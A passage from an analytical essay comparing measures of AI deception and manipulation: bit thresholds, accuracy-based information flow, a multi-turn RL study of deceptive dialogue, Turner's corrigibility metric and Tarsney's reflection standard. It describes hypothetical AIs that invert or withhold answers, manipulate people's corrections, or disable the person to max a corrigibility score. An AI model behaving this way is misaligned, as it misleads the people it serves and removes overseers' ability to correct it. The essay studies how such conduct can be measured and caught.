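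The minimum needs adjusting before anyone could apply it. It should cover only the questions that belong to the public task. The silent AI in the table handles bills, and residents know that, so it is unreasonable to fail it for saying nothing about water. A fraction of H(E) would also work better than a fixed number, because the minimum should depend on how much there is to learn. If the water is safe on 99% of days, the question has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so no adviser could convey 0.5.

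Some evidence should also stay private. Clarkson and Schneider prove that leakage and suppression add up to a constant, so a program can only protect a secret by suppressing it. For example, if the year of birth is already known, a database that publishes people's month and year of birth instead of the full date leaks about 3.6 bits and suppresses the other 4.9. An AI with access to medical records would face the same trade-off.

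The score also depends on the person. An honest AI fails with a resident who distrusts all AI, because that resident learns nothing from it. If the resident has already read the laboratory result, even a silent AI passes, because the resident's belief already matches the facts perfectly.

### A slanted inquiry that meets the minimum

Two prosecutors who want convictions for different reasons both stay within the ceiling, so only the minimum can rule out their inquiries. A minimum of 0.5 bits rejects the slanted inquiry, which conveys only 0.28 bits about guilt. It also rejects the fair but limited inquiry, which conveys no more than that but does improve the judge's verdicts.

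The prosecutor can also adapt. The best inquiry for getting convictions under this minimum would divide 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty, roughly as follows:

- It proves the guilt of 11 guilty defendants.
- It gives an ambiguous result for the other 19 guilty defendants and for 19 innocent ones.
- It clears the remaining 51 innocent defendants.

An ambiguous result leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 50%, so the judge convicts all 38 defendants with ambiguous results as well as the 11. The inquiry conveys 0.5 bits and leads to 49 convictions, 19 of them wrong. The fair but limited inquiry that fails the test would have led to about 3 wrongful convictions.

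When the minimum rises by 0.1 bits, the prosecutor loses only about 5 convictions in 100. At 0.8 bits, the prosecutor can still convict about 4 innocent people. Only a minimum of 0.88 bits removes the slant completely. That minimum amounts to full disclosure, which a rule could require directly without counting bits.

### When every version inverts

Suppose the laboratory writes "negative" when it finds no bacteria, and every version of the AI mistakes "negative" for bad news. The versions may differ in which brand of kettle they aim to sell, but all tell residents that safe water is unsafe and unsafe water is safe.

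Every resident is wrong, yet this AI scores 0 bits against the ceiling, because the ceiling doesn't count influence that is the same under every objective. It also scores a full bit against the minimum under every objective, because mutual information doesn't change when beliefs swap labels.

Clarkson and Schneider deliberately made their measure insensitive to labels. They say that a program suppresses nothing if it outputs the right answer with its bits in reverse order, or XORed with a known constant, because "any knowledgeable user" could recover the answer. The residents don't know how the answer was encoded, so they can't recover it.

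A developer would probably notice an AI that was wrong about everything, but not every answer has to be inverted. Like the friend who usually lied about the coin toss, an AI that is right only 10% of the time conveys 0.53 bits, which is enough to pass. A shared mistake could also be limited to questions that nobody has checked.

### Counting accuracy instead

Computer security already has a measure that treats being misled as a loss. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, define the flow of information as the improvement in the accuracy of an observer's belief. If the truth is s, it equals

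log₂ [probability given to s afterwards / probability given to s before].

This is the change in the logarithmic score described earlier. A negative value means misinformation.

Their motivating case is an attacker who is 98% sure that a password is A, with 1% each on B and C, when it is actually C. The attacker tries A, the program rejects it, and the attacker now gives B and C 50% each. Uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so a measure based on uncertainty would show no leak. But the attacker's probability for the correct password has risen from 1% to 50%, a gain of log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits.

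A second program copies a secret bit correctly 99% of the time and flips it otherwise. An observer who starts at 50% and knows how the program works becomes 99% sure that the output is correct. The observer's accuracy rises by 0.99 bits if the output is correct and falls by 5.64 bits if it is flipped, but their uncertainty drops by 0.92 bits in both cases.

Now suppose residents start at 50% and end up 99% sure of whatever the AI tells them about the water. Each AI gets a score of its own, with no second objective to compare it with:

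| AI | I(E;B) | Average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the truth | 1 bit | +0.99 bits |
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Always says "safe" | 0 | −2.33 bits |
| Reports the opposite | 1 bit | −5.64 bits |

This ranking is right, and unlike I(E;B), it separates the silent AI from the one that always reassures people. Requiring a minimum gain in accuracy instead of a minimum I(E;B) would stop the AI that always inverts.

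Under this measure, a person who becomes completely certain of something false loses infinitely many bits, so one such person would swamp any average. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2009) suggest allowing only beliefs that leave every possibility some minimum probability. The observer in their model also knows the program and updates on that knowledge. They prove that under this assumption, a program that makes no random choices can never misinform, because the truth makes its output certain, so seeing that output can only raise the probability of the truth. An AI that always inverts is such a program, so a tester has to ask residents what they believe instead of calculating what they should believe.

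Measuring accuracy also distinguishes the two judges whose beliefs carried the same number of bits. When the slanted inquiry points to an innocent defendant's guilt, the informed judge loses 0.49 bits of accuracy, while the naive judge, who becomes certain of guilt, loses infinitely many. But the informed judge still gains 0.28 bits on average, and we can't tell from an average gain in accuracy that someone chose the inquiry to get convictions.

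*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to conversations. One language model plays, for example, a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house, and another plays the buyer. The paper's score is how much further the buyer's beliefs about the house are from the truth at the end than at the start. The paper compares this score with several alternatives, including one that measures only how far the beliefs moved, roughly as a bit cap does. Across 60 conversations, the paper's score correlated with people's ratings of deceptiveness at 0.79, and the size of the movement correlated at 0.74. That difference is small for so few conversations, and the buyer's beliefs were themselves a model's estimates.

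The score was also useful for training. A model trained to lower it scored 0.11, while a standard version of similar size scored 0.49. The trained model was less successful as a seller (0.40 instead of 0.53), but Abdulhai and colleagues do not consider this a significant sacrifice.

All this was possible because the researchers had recorded the true features of every house. When nobody knows the answer, or people disagree about who does, whoever writes the answer key for an accuracy score decides what counts as accurate.

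### Bits from the person to the AI

Safety researcher Alex Turner avoids the question of truth by counting bits in the other direction. Turner's *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021) measures how much a person can change what an AI will do. A policy is a rule for how to act in every situation, and the measure is

max I(person's policy now; AI's policy at a later time),

given the current situation and the AI's current policy. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the person could think of following. Here a high number is good. If the person could reliably install any of eight new policies, the score would be 3 bits. If the AI disables the person first, it is zero.

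Turner thinks manipulation lowers this number because it overrides the person's policy. An honest shoe seller's customer buys red shoes if they like red and blue if they like blue, but a manipulator's customer buys red either way. Similarly, if an AI manipulates people into installing the same new policy whatever they originally wanted, their original policies no longer affect the result. If manipulation blocked a random quarter of corrections in the example with eight policies, the number would fall from 3 bits to 2.25.

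Persuasion should not change the score, because a person could follow a policy of ignoring persuasion. Turner means persuasion with true and unfiltered considerations, which is a demanding condition for any adviser that has to summarize.

Turner presented this as a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, not as a solution, and listed several failures. An AI gets the maximum score if it installs the opposite of whatever the person asks for (the inversion problem again), or if it kills the person just before changing its policy as requested. An AI might also steer people into changing only its behavior in situations that will never arise, although this would lower the score if people could otherwise choose any possible policy. Turner called the quantity hard to measure and "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against."

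Readers raised other objections. One imagined 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. An AI that lets people choose freely among the bad ones scores about 166 bits, while one that offers only the good ones scores about 100. Another reader pointed out that the maximum may depend on human policies that nobody would follow, so an AI could obey only people who first agreed to be tortured and still score well. The same reader objected that Turner's toy model, in which an AI and a person choose the color of a room, labels certain actions as manipulation in advance. In a real system, anything the designer forgot to label would be allowed.

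So this number can't replace the minimum for evidence, but it might complement it. Residents who can still correct their AI have some protection against a mistake that all its versions share, once they discover it.

### What the person would believe on reflection

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes judging a statement by what the person it influences would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, instead of by a count of bits or an answer key. These conditions require only that the person has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move the person's belief further from the one they would endorse under these conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to a choice.

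Suppose someone starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question and would settle on 70% under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that lowers their belief is deceptive. So is one that raises it to 95%, because it leaves them 25 points from 70% instead of 20. A statement that raises it to 85% is acceptable, although it also exaggerates.

Tarsney deliberately avoids using truth as the standard. An AI that aimed to give people true or well-supported beliefs might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to keep them from overreacting. Deciding when hiding evidence was benign would require contested judgments about what is rational, so in practice AI systems would promote the beliefs of their developers or regulators. Tarsney's standard doesn't depend on hidden goals either. Tarsney points out that advertisements can manipulate people who know exactly what they are for.

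This standard handles several cases that counting bits could not. Residents who saw the laboratory result and had time to understand it would reject what the inverting AI told them. The summary that left out a duplicate complaint and the slanted account both bring people to 75%. Readers of the summary would still be at 75% if they knew that both complaints came from one household, but readers of the slanted account would be at 50% if they had all the facts, so only the slanted account is deceptive.

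An AI that says nothing still passes, because it influences nobody, so a minimum for evidence would remain useful. The prosecutor may also pass, because "available" information means records that exist, and the prosecutor decides which tests anyone runs. A judge who studied every record of the slanted inquiry would have only its findings, and would endorse a belief of 50%.

Applying the standard is a much bigger problem. A tester would have to measure many people's beliefs on many questions before they hear from the AI, after they hear from it, and again after something close to full information and reflection. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours for a single model and calls it "not remotely realistic" at scale, especially since developers can cheaply produce new variants of each model.

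The reference point also has weaknesses. Tarsney does not assume that people reason well under semi-ideal conditions, because that would bring back the contested judgments. As a result, someone who would still believe a conspiracy theory after weeks of study counts as deceived by an AI that talks them out of it. The order and wording of the information may also affect what people conclude, so someone has to choose how to present it. Finally, an AI that discovered something true and surprising, as Byrnes hopes AI will, could move people away from what they would conclude from everything previously available. To avoid counting as deceptive, it would have to make its evidence public first.

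Tarsney's practical proposal is to train "defensive" AI systems that add context to what other AIs write. Developers would reward these systems for moving people toward conclusions that others reached after sustained inquiry, so they would need to make the expensive measurements only about once per generation of models. Tarsney argues that a defender has an advantage because it is easier to lead people toward what they would believe on reflection than away from it. But a defensive system would itself influence a great many beliefs. Tarsney accepts that it would first have to stop making things up, and that making it compulsory would require strong assurance that its training was politically neutral.
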